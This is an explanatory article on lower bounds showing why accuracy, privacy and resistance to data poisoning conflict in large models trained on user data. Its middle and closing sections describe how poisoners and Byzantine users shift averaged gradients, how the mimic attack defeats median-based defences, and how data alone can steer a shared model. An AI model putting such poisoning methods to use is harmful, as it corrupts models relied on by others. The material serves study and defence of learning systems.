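# Statistical lower bounds on robust and private learning: why high accuracy may conflict with resistance to data poisoning

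## The claimed conflict and the terms needed to state it

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes, such as web pages, forum conversations and books. Relying on so many strangers creates two security problems. Some contributors may plant examples to change what the model learns, an attack called data poisoning. Honest contributors may have written private information that the finished model can repeat to anyone who asks.

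Research on both problems is about twenty years old. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. In the same year, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published differential privacy, now the leading mathematical definition of privacy in data analysis. Researchers have developed defences and also proved lower bounds, which are theorems that establish a minimum error for every defence of a given kind, including those that nobody has invented yet.

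In *SoK*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) use statistical lower bounds to argue that a large AI model trained on the data of many different people cannot be both highly accurate and secure, where "secure" covers privacy and resistance to poisoning. They argue that better algorithms will not remove the conflict, because it comes from the learning problem itself.

One of their examples is the unfinished sentence "the greatest of all time tennis player is". Some people would complete it with Roger Federer, others with Novak Djokovic or Rafael Nadal, and none of these answers is a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer collects completions from 100 accounts and gets 40 for Federer, 35 for Djokovic and 25 for Nadal. The developer knows that 10 accounts are fake and all back the same player, but not which 10. If the fakes back Djokovic, the honest accounts split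 40–25–25 and Federer leads. If they back Federer, the honest accounts split 30–35–25 and Djokovic leads. The data are identical either way, so no way of processing them can recover the honest split.

In another example, the sentence is "the capital of France is", and ninety accounts write Paris while ten write Lyon. If at most ten accounts are fake, most of the honest ones wrote Paris, whichever accounts are fake. In the tennis example, the fake accounts could pass as honest because the honest accounts disagreed.

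### Training as repeated averaging

In these theorems, a model is a list of d numbers, called its parameters and written θ. A loss function measures how badly the model fits the data, and it is large when the model gives low probability to the text people wrote. Let Lᵢ(θ) be the loss on user i's data, with N users in all. Developers train the model by searching for a θ that makes the sum of these losses small.

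The search goes in small steps. At each step the training program computes a gradient gᵢ for each user, a vector of d numbers giving the rate at which that user's loss changes with each parameter. The program then averages the gradients and moves θ a little way against the average:

θ ← θ − γ · (1/N) · Σᵢ gᵢ

where γ sets the size of the step. Real systems use a random batch of examples at each step and not everybody's data, but the operation is still an average, and whoever can shift the average can shift the model.

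Training reduces to averaging when each user has a vector xᵢ and the loss is half the squared distance, ½‖θ − xᵢ‖². The gradient is then θ − xᵢ, and the gradients average to zero exactly when θ is the mean of the xᵢ. The tennis example has this form if a vote for Federer is written as (1, 0, 0), for Djokovic as (0, 1, 0) and for Nadal as (0, 0, 1). The trained model is then the mean of the votes, (0.40, 0.35, 0.25).

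### Poisoners and Byzantine users

NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data, by inserting samples or modifying existing ones. An availability attack uses poisoning to degrade the model for everyone. A targeted attack changes the output on only a few chosen inputs, and a backdoor attack trains the model to react to a pattern that the attacker later adds to an input.

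Theorists usually assume a more powerful attacker than this. A Byzantine user, a term borrowed from distributed computing, may send the training process anything. The difference matters most in federated learning, where users' devices compute the gradients and send them to a central server. A Byzantine device can send a vector that no dataset would produce, which a poisoner who only supplies text cannot do. Every poisoning attack can be carried out as a Byzantine attack by sending the gradients of the poisoned data, but the converse holds only under extra conditions.

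Of the N users, f are corrupted, a share of η = f/N. The other N − f are honest, and nobody knows which users are which. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) describe a sensible aim in this setting as a model with low average loss over the honest users only. They assume throughout that η is below one half, because no algorithm can in general come near that aim when half or more of the users are corrupted.

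An "honest" user, in this narrow sense, follows the procedure and supplies their own data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that many such users write hate speech and misinformation that nobody should want a model to amplify. They therefore consider even the Byzantine model too optimistic.

### How far honest users differ

The technical word for differences between users is heterogeneity, and the theorems measure it in two ways. The simpler measure is a radius Δ. If every user's vector lies within distance Δ of the origin, then Δ caps the size of even the most extreme one. The other measure is a mean squared spread G². With ḡ(θ) for the average of the honest users' gradients, the condition is

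(1/(N − f)) · Σᵢ ‖gᵢ(θ) − ḡ(θ)‖² ≤ G² for every θ,

where the sum runs over honest users. Vectors inside a ball of radius Δ have a spread of at most Δ², and often much less, since a few outliers push up Δ more than they push up an average. In the tennis example Δ is 1 and the spread among honest users is about 0.65. For the capital of France the spread is zero.

The second condition is stricter than it looks because it must hold for every θ. Allouah and colleagues give a two-user example from ordinary regression, in which a single parameter θ multiplies an input to predict an output. One user holds the data point (input 1, output 0) and the other holds (input 0, output 1). Their gradients under squared loss are θ and 0, so the spread is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² when |θ| is large enough. Allouah and colleagues instead let the permitted spread grow with the overall gradient, replacing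 the right-hand side with G² + B²‖ḡ(θ)‖². Setting B to zero gives the original condition.

According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, users' gradients differ partly because people would complete "vaccines are" or "my name is" in different ways however much data was collected. They call this fundamental heterogeneity and contrast it with labelling photographs, where most people give the same answer. Gradients also differ because each user provides little data. Somebody who types 300 words a day produces about a million training examples in a decade, which is a tiny sample of everything that person might say and one-millionth of the parameter count of a trillion-parameter model. Even two people with identical habits would therefore provide quite different samples.

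The problem is far milder without heterogeneity. If most users are honest and each supplies plenty of data from the same distribution, known methods can learn despite the poisoners.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a limit on how much one person's data can affect what an algorithm puts out. Let M be a randomised algorithm, x the data of all users, and x′ the same data with one user removed. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

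Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

The standard definition also requires the same inequality with x and x′ exchanged. The output then gives an observer little evidence about whether a given person took part. The privacy budget ε is stricter when smaller, and δ is a small allowance for failure. A deterministic algorithm can satisfy the definition only if changing one user's data never changes its output, so a useful private algorithm has to add noise.

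The privacy budget ε is easy to misjudge because it appears in an exponent. With δ = 0 and ε = 0.1, one person's presence can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely. At ε = 3, the limit rises to about 20 times as likely. At ε = 14, a value that El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite from Apple's iOS 10, it is about 1.2 million times as likely, so the guarantee is very weak.

A privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. User-level privacy covers everything a user supplied. Record-level privacy covers a single item, such as the transaction or row given as examples in NIST's glossary entry for *event-level privacy*. Record-level privacy is weaker, especially when the same information appears in several records. If somebody mentions the same secret in five emails, each protected at ε = 3, the simple calculation for all five together gives a factor of exp(15), or more than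 three million. Finer accounting gives a lower figure, but El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that the guarantee still degrades fast.

Conventions also differ slightly on which datasets to compare. El-Mhamdi and colleagues compare a dataset with what remains after one user leaves, whereas the NIST glossary's entry for *bounded differential privacy* compares two datasets of equal size in which one person's data have changed. A change amounts to one removal and one addition, so when δ is zero, a removal guarantee of ε implies a change guarantee of 2ε.

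The theorems also depend heavily on whether users trust the server. A trusted server may have access to the raw data, and only the published model has to satisfy the inequality. With an untrusted server, each user's messages must satisfy it before they leave the device, which takes far more noise in total. Researchers call this stricter requirement local differential privacy.

Even the strict user-level version of differential privacy covers only what a person supplied, not what others wrote about them. For example, parents discuss their children's health by email, and removing a child's own data would not remove those emails. El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that differential privacy is hard to achieve and still not enough for text.

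### What a lower bound means

A lower bound is a proof that every algorithm in a stated class has error at least α on at least one input satisfying stated assumptions.

The order of "every" and "at least one" matters. A program that ignores its data and always prints "44% Federer" is right when the ten fakes back Djokovic, since the honest share is then 40 out of 90, and no theorem can rule out that kind of luck. But the same program is 11 points too high when the fakes back Federer, since the honest share is then 30 out of 90, or 33%. Every algorithm receives the same 100 completions in both situations, so it must give the same answer in both. The true shares are 11.1 points apart, so any single answer must miss one of them by at least 5.6 points, and the best compromise is the midpoint, 38.9%.

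A worst-case lower bound does not imply that errors are this large on most datasets, or on any real dataset. The bad input may be artificial and unlike anything a real attacker would produce. Some lower bounds instead concern the average error over a specified range of inputs, and these are harder to dismiss. The theorem may also bound a different quantity from the one that users of a model care about, such as the squared distance between two averages instead of the percentage of wrong answers.

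A lower bound's assumptions matter as much as its formula. Allouah and colleagues prove one that holds for any algorithm if the honest users' spread meets a condition and the loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a minimum amount of curvature everywhere. Their proof uses the same device as the tennis example, two sets of honest users that the algorithm cannot tell apart. A guarantee for all losses must cover bowl-shaped ones too, so the bound limits that guarantee. We can conclude less from it about a particular neural network trained on one dataset, whose loss may not be bowl-shaped.

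According to NIST, modern cryptography can often rely on formal proofs, but widely used machine-learning algorithms have no comparable security proofs, and most defences are used because they appear to work. A new attack can break such a defence, and a better defence can then stop the attack. A valid lower bound ends this cycle for the cases it covers, because no defence can get around the bound without changing one of its assumptions.

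Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2023), in *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning*, attribute the conflict to the habit of assuming the worst case, with fully malicious users who coordinate perfectly and no trusted party. They point out that many real attackers coordinate poorly and that many real systems have some intermediary that users can partly trust.

### The argument in five premises

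With these terms the case that El-Mhamdi and colleagues make can be set out in order.

1. High accuracy requires more text than vetted sources hold, so developers turn to user-generated data. The English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, and all the world's books perhaps 10¹³, many of them unreliable. A billion people typing 300 words a day produce 10¹⁵ words in a decade.
2. High accuracy also requires models with a very large number of parameters that fit their training data closely and memorise part of it.
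3. The users who supply the data differ from one another, in what they want to say and in the small sample of it that reaches the developer.
4. Training a model securely is at least as hard as averaging users' vectors securely. Averaging is itself a learning problem, as the squared-distance example shows, so a method that solved every learning problem securely would have to solve that one.
5. Secure averaging has an error floor. With poisoners present the floor rises with their share and with the radius Δ, and under differential privacy it also rises with the number of parameters.

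El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that security requires a drastic loss of performance, and that models built in a race for accuracy will remain vulnerable to manipulation and leaks of private data. They call for a moratorium on the large-scale deployment and commercialisation of large AI models. In the first version of their paper, from September 2022, they also called for a halt to large-scale development.

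Guerraoui and Stephan, who helped write the survey, later qualified the claim. In a position paper with Allouah, they describe it as the view that large models cannot be accurate, private and tamper-resilient at once "without unrealistic assumptions on data and compute".

The five premises are not all equally well established. The error floor for averaging follows from two theorems. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove the one on poisoning in half a page and adapt the one on privacy from earlier work. How high the floor is in practice depends on numbers that are judgements about the world. El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow roughly as the square root of the parameter count, and they regard one malicious user in a thousand as an extremely optimistic guess, given that Facebook removed billions of fake accounts in 2019 alone.

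The step from averaging to training is partly a theorem. A fully general secure learner would certainly have to be a secure averager. The claim that training an actual language model is at least as hard as averaging is an inference, and the paper says only that it "seems" so. Theorists have also proved that some learning problems require memorisation, but the beliefs that language is one of them and that making models bigger will keep improving them come from experience. The claims that training needs user-generated text and that users differ are entirely empirical. For the second, the paper cites research in which analysts identify the writer of a message from its style alone.

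These empirical premises date from 2022 and 2023. The paper traces the growth of models from 213 million parameters in 2017 to 175 billion in 2020, with OpenAI's GPT-3, and 1.6 trillion in early 2021, and reports no significant diminishing returns up to that point. As evidence of what training data contains, it cites PaLM, a 2022 Google model trained on 50% social media conversations, 27% web pages, 13% books and 4% Wikipedia. The 2023 revision added ChatGPT, Microsoft's New Bing and Google's Bard to the list of systems it considered dangerous to deploy.

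## Why poisoned averages are less accurate when users differ

The proof of the error floor for poisoned averages is short and has the same structure as the tennis example. El-Mhamdi and colleagues take a ball of radius Δ and a vector u of length 1. N − f users send the vector −Δu, and the remaining f users send +Δu. The averaging program is given the number of corrupted users, f, and has to estimate the mean of the honest vectors.

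Two different honest groups fit this list.

- In the uniform case, the f users at +Δu are corrupted. Every honest vector is −Δu, so the honest mean is −Δu.
- In the mixed case, f of the users at −Δu are corrupted. The honest group consists of N − 2f users at −Δu and f users at +Δu, and its mean is −Δu + (2f/(N − f))·Δu.

The two means lie 2fΔ/(N − f) apart. The program receives the same list in both cases, so it gives the same answer. The distances from that answer to the two means add up to at least the gap between them, so one of the distances must be half the gap or more:

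error ≥ fΔ/(N − f).

Randomizing the program does not help, because the two expected errors still add up to at least the gap. El-Mhamdi and colleagues state their theorem for the squared error. Their bound is half the value that this proof gives, but they note in a footnote that the proof supports any value below the full one.

With 100 users, 10 of them corrupted, and Δ = 1, the possible honest means are 0.22 apart and the error is at least 0.11. For the tennis votes, the gap is only 0.16, because two different votes are √2 apart, while the vectors in the proof are 2 apart.

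A simple method comes close to this floor if Δ is known. It shortens every vector longer than Δ to length Δ and then takes the ordinary average. The shortening does not change honest vectors. The corrupted ones have a weight of f/N in the average, and each lies at most 2Δ from the honest mean, so the error is at most 2fΔ/N, which is less than twice the floor. A more sophisticated defence can therefore reduce the worst-case error by at most a factor of two, unless it uses more information about the honest users than the radius Δ.

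### The same floor in terms of spread

The radius Δ depends on the most extreme user, so theorems about training mostly use the mean squared spread G². Converting the floor takes two lines of algebra. Let p = f/(N − f). In the mixed case, a share p of the honest users sits at +Δu and the rest at −Δu, which gives a spread of

G² = 4Δ²·p(1 − p).

The squared error is at least p²Δ². Substituting for Δ² gives

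squared error ≥ (1/4) · p/(1 − p) · G² = (1/4) · f/(N − 2f) · G².

For 10 corrupted users in 100 and Δ = 1, G² is about 0.40 and both formulas give a floor of 0.012.

Reducing the number of corrupted users from 10 to one lowers the floor by a factor of about 120 if Δ is fixed, but only about 12 if G² is fixed. The drop is smaller with G² fixed because a limit on the average spread still allows a few honest users to be very far from everyone else, and the fewer they are, the farther away they can be. Even if only one user is corrupted, one such honest outlier could be mistaken for that user.

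Allouah and colleagues prove the corresponding result for training. Let α be the amount by which the honest users' average loss at the trained θ exceeds its lowest possible value. The result also involves μ, the minimum curvature of that average loss: moving a distance r away from the minimum raises the loss by at least μr²/2. For B = 0, which means a fixed limit on the spread, they show that no algorithm can guarantee an α below

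(1/(8μ)) · f/(N − 2f) · G².

This matches the calculation above, including the constant. When the loss is half the squared distance, μ is 1 and α is half the squared error, so the constant 1/4 in the squared error becomes 1/8 in α.

The argument also applies to training on random batches. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs two training problems with different minima for which a robust averaging rule returns the same result at every step, so training must miss at least one of the minima. This error arises only when honest users differ and some users are corrupted. If the honest users were identical, there would be no second problem to confuse with the first, and without corrupted users the program could average all users' contributions.

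### Why fewer than half can be enough

A fixed G² excludes ordinary regression, so Allouah and colleagues use the looser limit G² + B²‖ḡ(θ)‖², known as (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity. G² limits how much honest users disagree at the minimum, where the average honest gradient ḡ(θ) is zero, and B² limits how fast the disagreement may grow elsewhere.

Under this condition, Allouah and colleagues prove that an algorithm can guarantee a finite error α only if

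f/N < 1/(2 + B²),

and that the error it guarantees is then at least

(1/(8μ)) · f/(N − (2 + B²)f) · G².

The breakdown point is 1/(2 + B²), which is one half when B = 0, one quarter when B² = 2 and one tenth when B² = 8. The floor rises steeply as the fraction of corrupted users approaches this point. With B² = 2 and μ = 1, the floor is 0.02·G² when 10% of users are corrupted, 0.13·G² at 20% and 0.75·G² at 24%.

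An example with B² = 2 shows how corrupting a quarter of the users can prevent any algorithm from guaranteeing an accurate answer. The model has a single parameter θ, and 25 of the 100 users are corrupted. For 50 users, θ makes no difference to the loss, so their gradients are always zero. Another 25 users have data that fit best at θ = 0, and the last 25 have data that fit best at θ = 1,000. Either group of 25 may be the corrupted one, so the best θ for the honest users may be 0 or 1,000, and any answer is at least 500 away from one of them. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number increases this unavoidable error in proportion, so no finite guarantee is possible.

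These users satisfy the condition with B² = 2 and G = 0. In either case, 25 of the 75 honest users have some gradient g and the other 50 have a gradient of zero. The 75 gradients average g/3, and their spread is (1/3)(2/3)g², which is twice (g/3)². Allouah and colleagues use a more general version of this construction, in which the middle group has a very slight preference instead of none.

The corrupted users in this example equal in number the honest users whose data are relevant to θ, but they are far from a majority of all users. If language models behave similarly, a developer who counts fake accounts as a share of all accounts will underestimate the danger on subjects that few honest people write about.

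Two later papers adopt the same limit. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives 1/(2 + B²) as the highest breakdown point any distributed algorithm can achieve. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) describes the limit as tight and studies how the differences between gradients change during training.

It is much less clear how large B is in practice. Allouah and colleagues show that B² = 2L/μ − 1 is always large enough for convex losses, where L is the greatest curvature of any single honest user's loss. If L is 100 times μ, this gives B² = 199 and a breakdown point of about 0.5%. But the formula can overstate B. For the squared-distance loss, it gives B² = 1, while the true value is zero because the users' gradients differ by the same amount at every θ.

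### What happened in small experiments

Allouah and colleagues tested the theory on a least-squares regression with seven honest and three Byzantine users. Each honest user held a single data point that no one else had, which made the differences between users extreme. The Byzantine users tried four attacks, including reversing the sign of their gradients and copying an honest user. The server used a robust rule instead of the plain average, and training still converged, though more slowly than without the attackers.

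Theory based on a fixed G² cannot explain this success, because no fixed G² covers least-squares regression. The (G,B) theory can, but the experiment is a lenient test of it. A corrupted share of 30% is below the breakdown point only if B² is less than 4/3, and the experiment does not show that it was. The four attacks may have failed only because they were weaker than the worst possible attack.

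A second experiment found a breakdown well below one half. Ten honest users trained a simple classifier on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and each user held images of only one digit. Between one and nine Byzantine users sent gradients with the sign reversed. All four robust averaging rules tested failed to converge once the Byzantine share exceeded one quarter, which first happened with four attackers among 14 users. One quarter is also the breakdown point for B² = 2. The match is suggestive, but the failure of four rules does not prove that other rules would also fail.

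### The squared error of one million

El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a model of d = 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in every thousand. They conclude that nobody can guarantee a squared error below 10⁶. The arithmetic is right if Δ is about √d, as they assume. Δ² is then about 10¹², and multiplying it by a factor of about (1/1,000)² for the corrupted share gives 10⁶.

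Yet this squared error of 10⁶ is only one-millionth of Δ². The error itself is 1,000 and the radius Δ is 1,000,000, so the estimate is off by 0.1% of the radius. The squared error is large because it adds up small errors across a trillion coordinates. If a typical coordinate of a user's vector has size 1, an error of 0.001 in each is enough to produce it. Measuring the vectors in units of Δ would change the squared error to 0.000001 without changing the attack.

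The number of parameters, d, affects the poisoning bound only through the assumption about Δ. The privacy bound includes d in its formula and adds its own error. The poisoning proof also works in one dimension. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) likewise derives its lower bound for robust gradient descent from two honest users and a single parameter.

The assumption that Δ grows like √d also depends on how much data each user has. El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that a gradient averaged over m examples differs from the user's long-run average by about σ√(d/m), where σ is the noise in one coordinate of one example's gradient. If σ = 1, d = 10¹² and m is the million words that a person might type in a decade, this distance is 1,000, compared with 1,000,000 for a single example. If sampling noise were the only difference between users, the floor on the squared error would fall from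 a million to about one. Lasting differences in what people want to say would not shrink in this way, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues do not measure how these differences grow with the size of the model.

So the headline number overstates the problem, but an error of 0.1% of Δ can still be serious, because training depends on the direction of the honest average, and that average may be far shorter than Δ.

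Suppose 500 users send +Δu, 500 send −Δu, and one of the thousand is corrupted. If the corrupted user sent +Δu, the honest mean is −Δu/999, and if the corrupted user sent −Δu, it is +Δu/999. The program receives the same messages in both cases, so it has no way to determine whether to move forwards or backwards. Any answer is wrong by at least Δ/999 in one of the cases, which is the entire length of the honest mean. In the uniform case of the original proof, the honest mean has length Δ, so the same absolute error is 0.1% of it.

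As a rule of thumb, the relative error can reach about ηΔ divided by the length of the honest mean. With one corrupted user in a thousand, the error can reach about 10% when the mean's length is Δ/100, and about 100% when it is Δ/1,000. Differences between users shorten the mean because gradients that point in different directions cancel. The average of a million unrelated vectors of length Δ has length about Δ/1,000, though an average of only unrelated vectors would contain little worth learning.

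This matters most late in training. As θ approaches the minimum of the honest loss, the average honest gradient shrinks to zero, while individual users may go on pulling in different directions. A fixed amount of poison therefore has more and more influence compared with the honest signal. Allouah and colleagues give a version of their bound for losses that are not bowl-shaped, where the aim is to find a θ at which the average honest gradient is close to zero. No algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient length below

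(1/4) · f/(N − (2 + B²)f) · G².

With B = 0 and one corrupted user in a thousand, the length is about 1.6% of G. Attackers may be able to stall training at roughly that point. This figure does not measure how such a stall would affect a finished language model's answers.

### Averaging rules that approach the floor

Many robust averaging rules look for a typical vector, so they fail when no user is typical. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2022) gives the example of an odd number of users whose values alternate between +1 and −1. Even with no attacker, the mean is close to zero but the median is +1 or −1.

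They found the same problem in training. On a version of MNIST in which some digits were much rarer than others and users held different digits, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy without any attackers. Taking the median of each coordinate reached only 80.4%, because the model had learned little beyond the most common digits.

Karimireddy and colleagues also designed an attack called mimic, in which every Byzantine user copies the same honest user. No filter can recognise the copies as fake, because each is a real gradient from an honest user, but together they make that user's data look more typical than it is. With five attackers among 25 users, the coordinate-wise median fell to 64.3% accuracy, while plain averaging, which has no defence against cruder attacks, stayed at 92.7%.

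Their remedy is bucketing, in which the server shuffles the users' vectors, divides them into small buckets and gives each bucket's average to a robust rule. Buckets of two halve the expected squared differences between honest entries. But one corrupted user can corrupt a whole bucket's average, so the corrupted share may double. If 10 of 100 users are corrupted, up to 10 of the 50 buckets are bad. In the two experiments above, buckets of two raised the median's accuracy from 80.4% to 95.6% without attackers and from 64.3% to 78.6% under the mimic attack.

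Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, propose nearest-neighbour mixing, which does not depend on a favourable shuffle. The server replaces each vector with the average of the N − f vectors closest to it, counting the vector itself, and then applies a robust rule to the N new vectors. Each honest vector becomes an average over many users' data, which makes it a better estimate of the honest mean. The average that replaces an attacker's vector includes at least N − 2f honest vectors, which are the majority if fewer than a third of the users are corrupted.

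They compare rules using a number κ, defined so that the squared error is never more than κ times the honest spread. The two cases from the start of this section give a lower bound on κ. In the uniform case the honest spread is zero, so a rule with any finite κ must return exactly −Δu. It then returns the same answer in the mixed case, where that answer is wrong by the whole gap between the means. The squared error there is f/(N − 2f) times the spread, so κ must be at least f/(N − 2f). This is four times the earlier lower bound because the earlier argument allowed the program to answer halfway between the two means, and this definition does not.

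When combined with suitable rules, bucketing and mixing both achieve a final squared gradient of order (f/N)·G², provided B = 0 and the corrupted share is not too close to the limit the rule can handle. This matches the lower bound's proportional dependence on f/N and G². The bucketing guarantee holds on average over the random shuffles and batches, while the mixing guarantee does not require this averaging when users compute gradients on all their data.

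The match ignores constant factors, which are large. Krum is a rule that picks the user vector with the smallest total squared distance to its nearest neighbours. With one corrupted user in 100, the proven κ for Krum is about 6.1. Mixing lowers it to 0.57, while the theoretical minimum is 0.01. With 10 corrupted users in 100, the formula for mixing followed by Krum gives about 6.9, no better than the 6.8 for Krum alone. Mixing therefore has a proven advantage only when the corrupted share is small.

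It also helped at larger shares in experiments. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues trained a small neural network on MNIST with 17 users. Four were Byzantine, and the 13 honest users held very different mixtures of digits. The table shows the accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks. The geometric median, in the second row, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. The trimmed mean drops the f highest and f lowest values in each coordinate before averaging.

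| Robust rule | Rule alone | With bucketing | With nearest-neighbour mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Accuracy without attackers was 98.0%, so even the best combination lost 19 percentage points. Some of that loss may be unavoidable and some may come from weaknesses in the rules, but the experiment cannot separate the two. Bucketing was at a disadvantage with so many attackers, because four corrupted users can spoil four of nine buckets of two.

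The upper bounds extend to B above zero. For a rule with robustness κ, Allouah and colleagues show that the squared gradient settles at or below κG²/(1 − κB²), as long as κB² is less than 1. The smallest possible κ gives a bound of f/(N − (2 + B²)f)·G², which is four times the lower bound and has the same breakdown point. But they know of no rule that reaches this κ. If B² = 2, the constant proved for the trimmed mean guarantees convergence only up to a corrupted share of about 7%, while the theoretical limit is 25%. It is unknown whether closing this gap requires a better rule or only a better proof.

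Attackers can also slow training. The guaranteed speed of convergence falls by the factor 1 − κB², which is consistent with the slower training in the least-squares experiment. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether every robust method must slow down in this way.

### When honest users agree

All these floors vanish when G is zero and the corrupted share is below the breakdown point. In the simplest case, the server is averaging vectors and all honest users send the same one. Honest users are the majority, so the server can return the vector that most users sent, and the attackers have no influence.

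Real users never send identical vectors, but they may draw their data from the same distribution. If they do, an honest majority is enough as long as each user supplies plenty of data, because more data brings their gradients closer together. The estimate σ√(d/m) implies that a hundred times as much data brings a user's gradient ten times closer to the common average. Users can also reduce noise by sending a running average of their recent gradients, called momentum. In Karimireddy and colleagues' analysis, the error has one part proportional to ηG² that remains however long training lasts and another that shrinks as training continues. Only the shrinking part is left when users' distributions are identical.

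Training can withstand poisoning even when honest users have different data distributions, as long as one model suits them all. Karimireddy and colleagues consider the condition with G = 0 and B above zero. This allows no spread between honest users' gradients at the minimum of the average honest loss, so every honest user's gradient must be zero there. They prove that training can reach this minimum despite the attackers if B² is small enough compared with 1/η. They also argue that the condition usually holds because modern networks have enough parameters to fit every user's data at once.

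This is a difficulty for El-Mhamdi and colleagues, whose second premise is that large models fit their training data very closely, because the case for an unavoidable floor weakens as a model fits every honest user better. They would presumably reply with the tennis example. However many parameters a model has, it cannot give a probability of 100% to both Federer and Nadal after the same words, so the fans' gradients keep pointing in different directions. Honest users do not conflict in this way over how to complete "the capital of France is".

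The breakdown point also remains when the fit is perfect. In the example with 25 corrupted users among 100, G was zero, and one value of θ fit all the honest users perfectly. The server still could not find that value, because there were as many corrupted users as honest users with any data on the question.

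## From manipulated averages to manipulated models

The lower bounds on averaging error matter to a developer only if they carry over to training. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that they do by using the squared-distance loss, under which the best model θ is the mean of the honest users' vectors. A learner that came close to the best θ on every problem would have to estimate this mean more accurately than the bounds allow, so no learner can guarantee near-perfect results on every problem.

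This proves that every learner faces some hard problem, but the argument about large language models requires next-word prediction to be hard for every learner. For example, a learner that always outputs the most common answer is useless for estimating how the tennis votes split. If most users are honest, though, it is still perfectly secure on questions where honest users agree, such as the capital of France.

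Next-word prediction does contain averaging problems, though. The usual loss for a language model is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next word. If a sentence opening occurs many times and the model can set its probabilities freely, the honest users' loss is lowest when each word's probability equals the share of them who chose it. For the tennis sentence, the best probabilities are therefore the honest users' average vote. With ten fakes among the 100 accounts, no training method can guarantee an error below 5.6 percentage points from those votes alone. But a vote has length 1 however large the model is, so these errors stay at a few percentage points on contested sentences and do not grow with the number of parameters.

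### Learning and averaging as the same problem

*Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2020) proves a stronger, two-way link. It studies users who train a model together by exchanging messages, but the result also applies to training with a trusted server. An averager has constant C if its error never exceeds C times the largest distance between two honest vectors. A learner has constant C if it ends at a θ where the honest users' average gradient has length at most about C·K, where K is the largest distance between two honest users' gradients at the same θ. The theorems show how to convert an averager into a learner with the same C, and a learner into an averager with practically the same C.

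To build the learner, users compute gradients at every step and combine them with the averager. The combined gradient is off by at most C·K, apart from sampling noise, which users reduce by taking larger batches as training proceeds. As long as the true average gradient is longer than C·K, a small enough step still reduces the loss. Once it is shorter, attackers may be able to cancel it, and training can stall.

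The averager runs the learner on the losses ‖θ − xᵢ‖². User i's gradient is 2(θ − xᵢ), so K is twice the largest distance between two vectors. The norm of the average gradient is twice the distance from θ to the mean. The factors of two cancel, so the learner's guarantee bounds the distance from θ to the mean in terms of the largest distance between two vectors.

If all messages arrive on time, every averager has a C of at least f/(N − f), the fraction from the two-scenario proof. With 10 corrupted users among 100, C is at least 0.11, so on some learning problem attackers can keep the length of the average gradient at 11% of K.

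The losses do not have to be convex, so the theorem covers smooth neural networks. Without convexity, though, the theorem guarantees only a small gradient, which means that training has reached a flat place, and the model there may be poor. K must also be finite, which, like a fixed G², excludes ordinary regression whenever users have different inputs. Most importantly, the example showing that learning can be as hard as averaging is again the squared-distance problem. The equivalence therefore describes the worst loss function in a large class, and it does not show how close language modelling comes to that worst case.

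### What attackers can achieve with data alone

Someone who posts on a web forum can supply only text, not the arbitrary vectors that a Byzantine user can send. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows that for some models this restriction hardly weakens the attacker.

They study personalised learning, in which each user i has a local model θᵢ, tied to a shared model ρ by a penalty λ‖ρ − θᵢ‖². The attacker wants to bring ρ to some target. Suppose an attacker who sends arbitrary gradients can do this, and the gradients converge to a fixed vector g. The penalty on the attacker's local model θₐ has gradient 2λ(ρ − θₐ) with respect to ρ, so setting θₐ = ρ − g/(2λ) makes this gradient equal to g. The attacker then only has to make the system learn θₐ, which they can do by answering many ordinary questions as θₐ would.

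Suppose nine honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 0, and one attacker wants ρ to be 1. Under the squared penalty, ρ equals the mean of the ten local models, so the attacker supplies data that bring their own local model to 10.

The proof requires convex losses and an attack whose gradients converge. It also requires that a user who supplies enough data always gets a local model that fits them, whatever the other users do. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove this last property for linear and logistic regression, provided the questions are varied enough. It generally fails for deep networks, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing any output, so no amount of data can determine a unique parameter vector. The theory still applies if a developer trains only the last layer and the attacker can produce inputs with any desired internal representation.

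In linear regression, one poisoned example is enough to manipulate the model. Its input must grow in proportion to N and its label in proportion to N², so in a large system a simple outlier check would find it. About N² poisoned examples of normal size have the same effect and are less conspicuous.

Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested a gradient attack on MNIST, with one attacker against ten honest users who held 6,000 images each. The attacker's target model labelled every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2 and so on. The attack succeeded when the penalty was the squared distance, but failed when they used the unsquared distance, which limits any one user's pull to λ.

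They use the equivalence to show that, under data poisoning, no personalised learning algorithm can guarantee that the shared model's error stays below f/(N − f) times the largest distance between two honest users' preferred models. This is the same lower bound as for averaging, but here the attackers only supply data.

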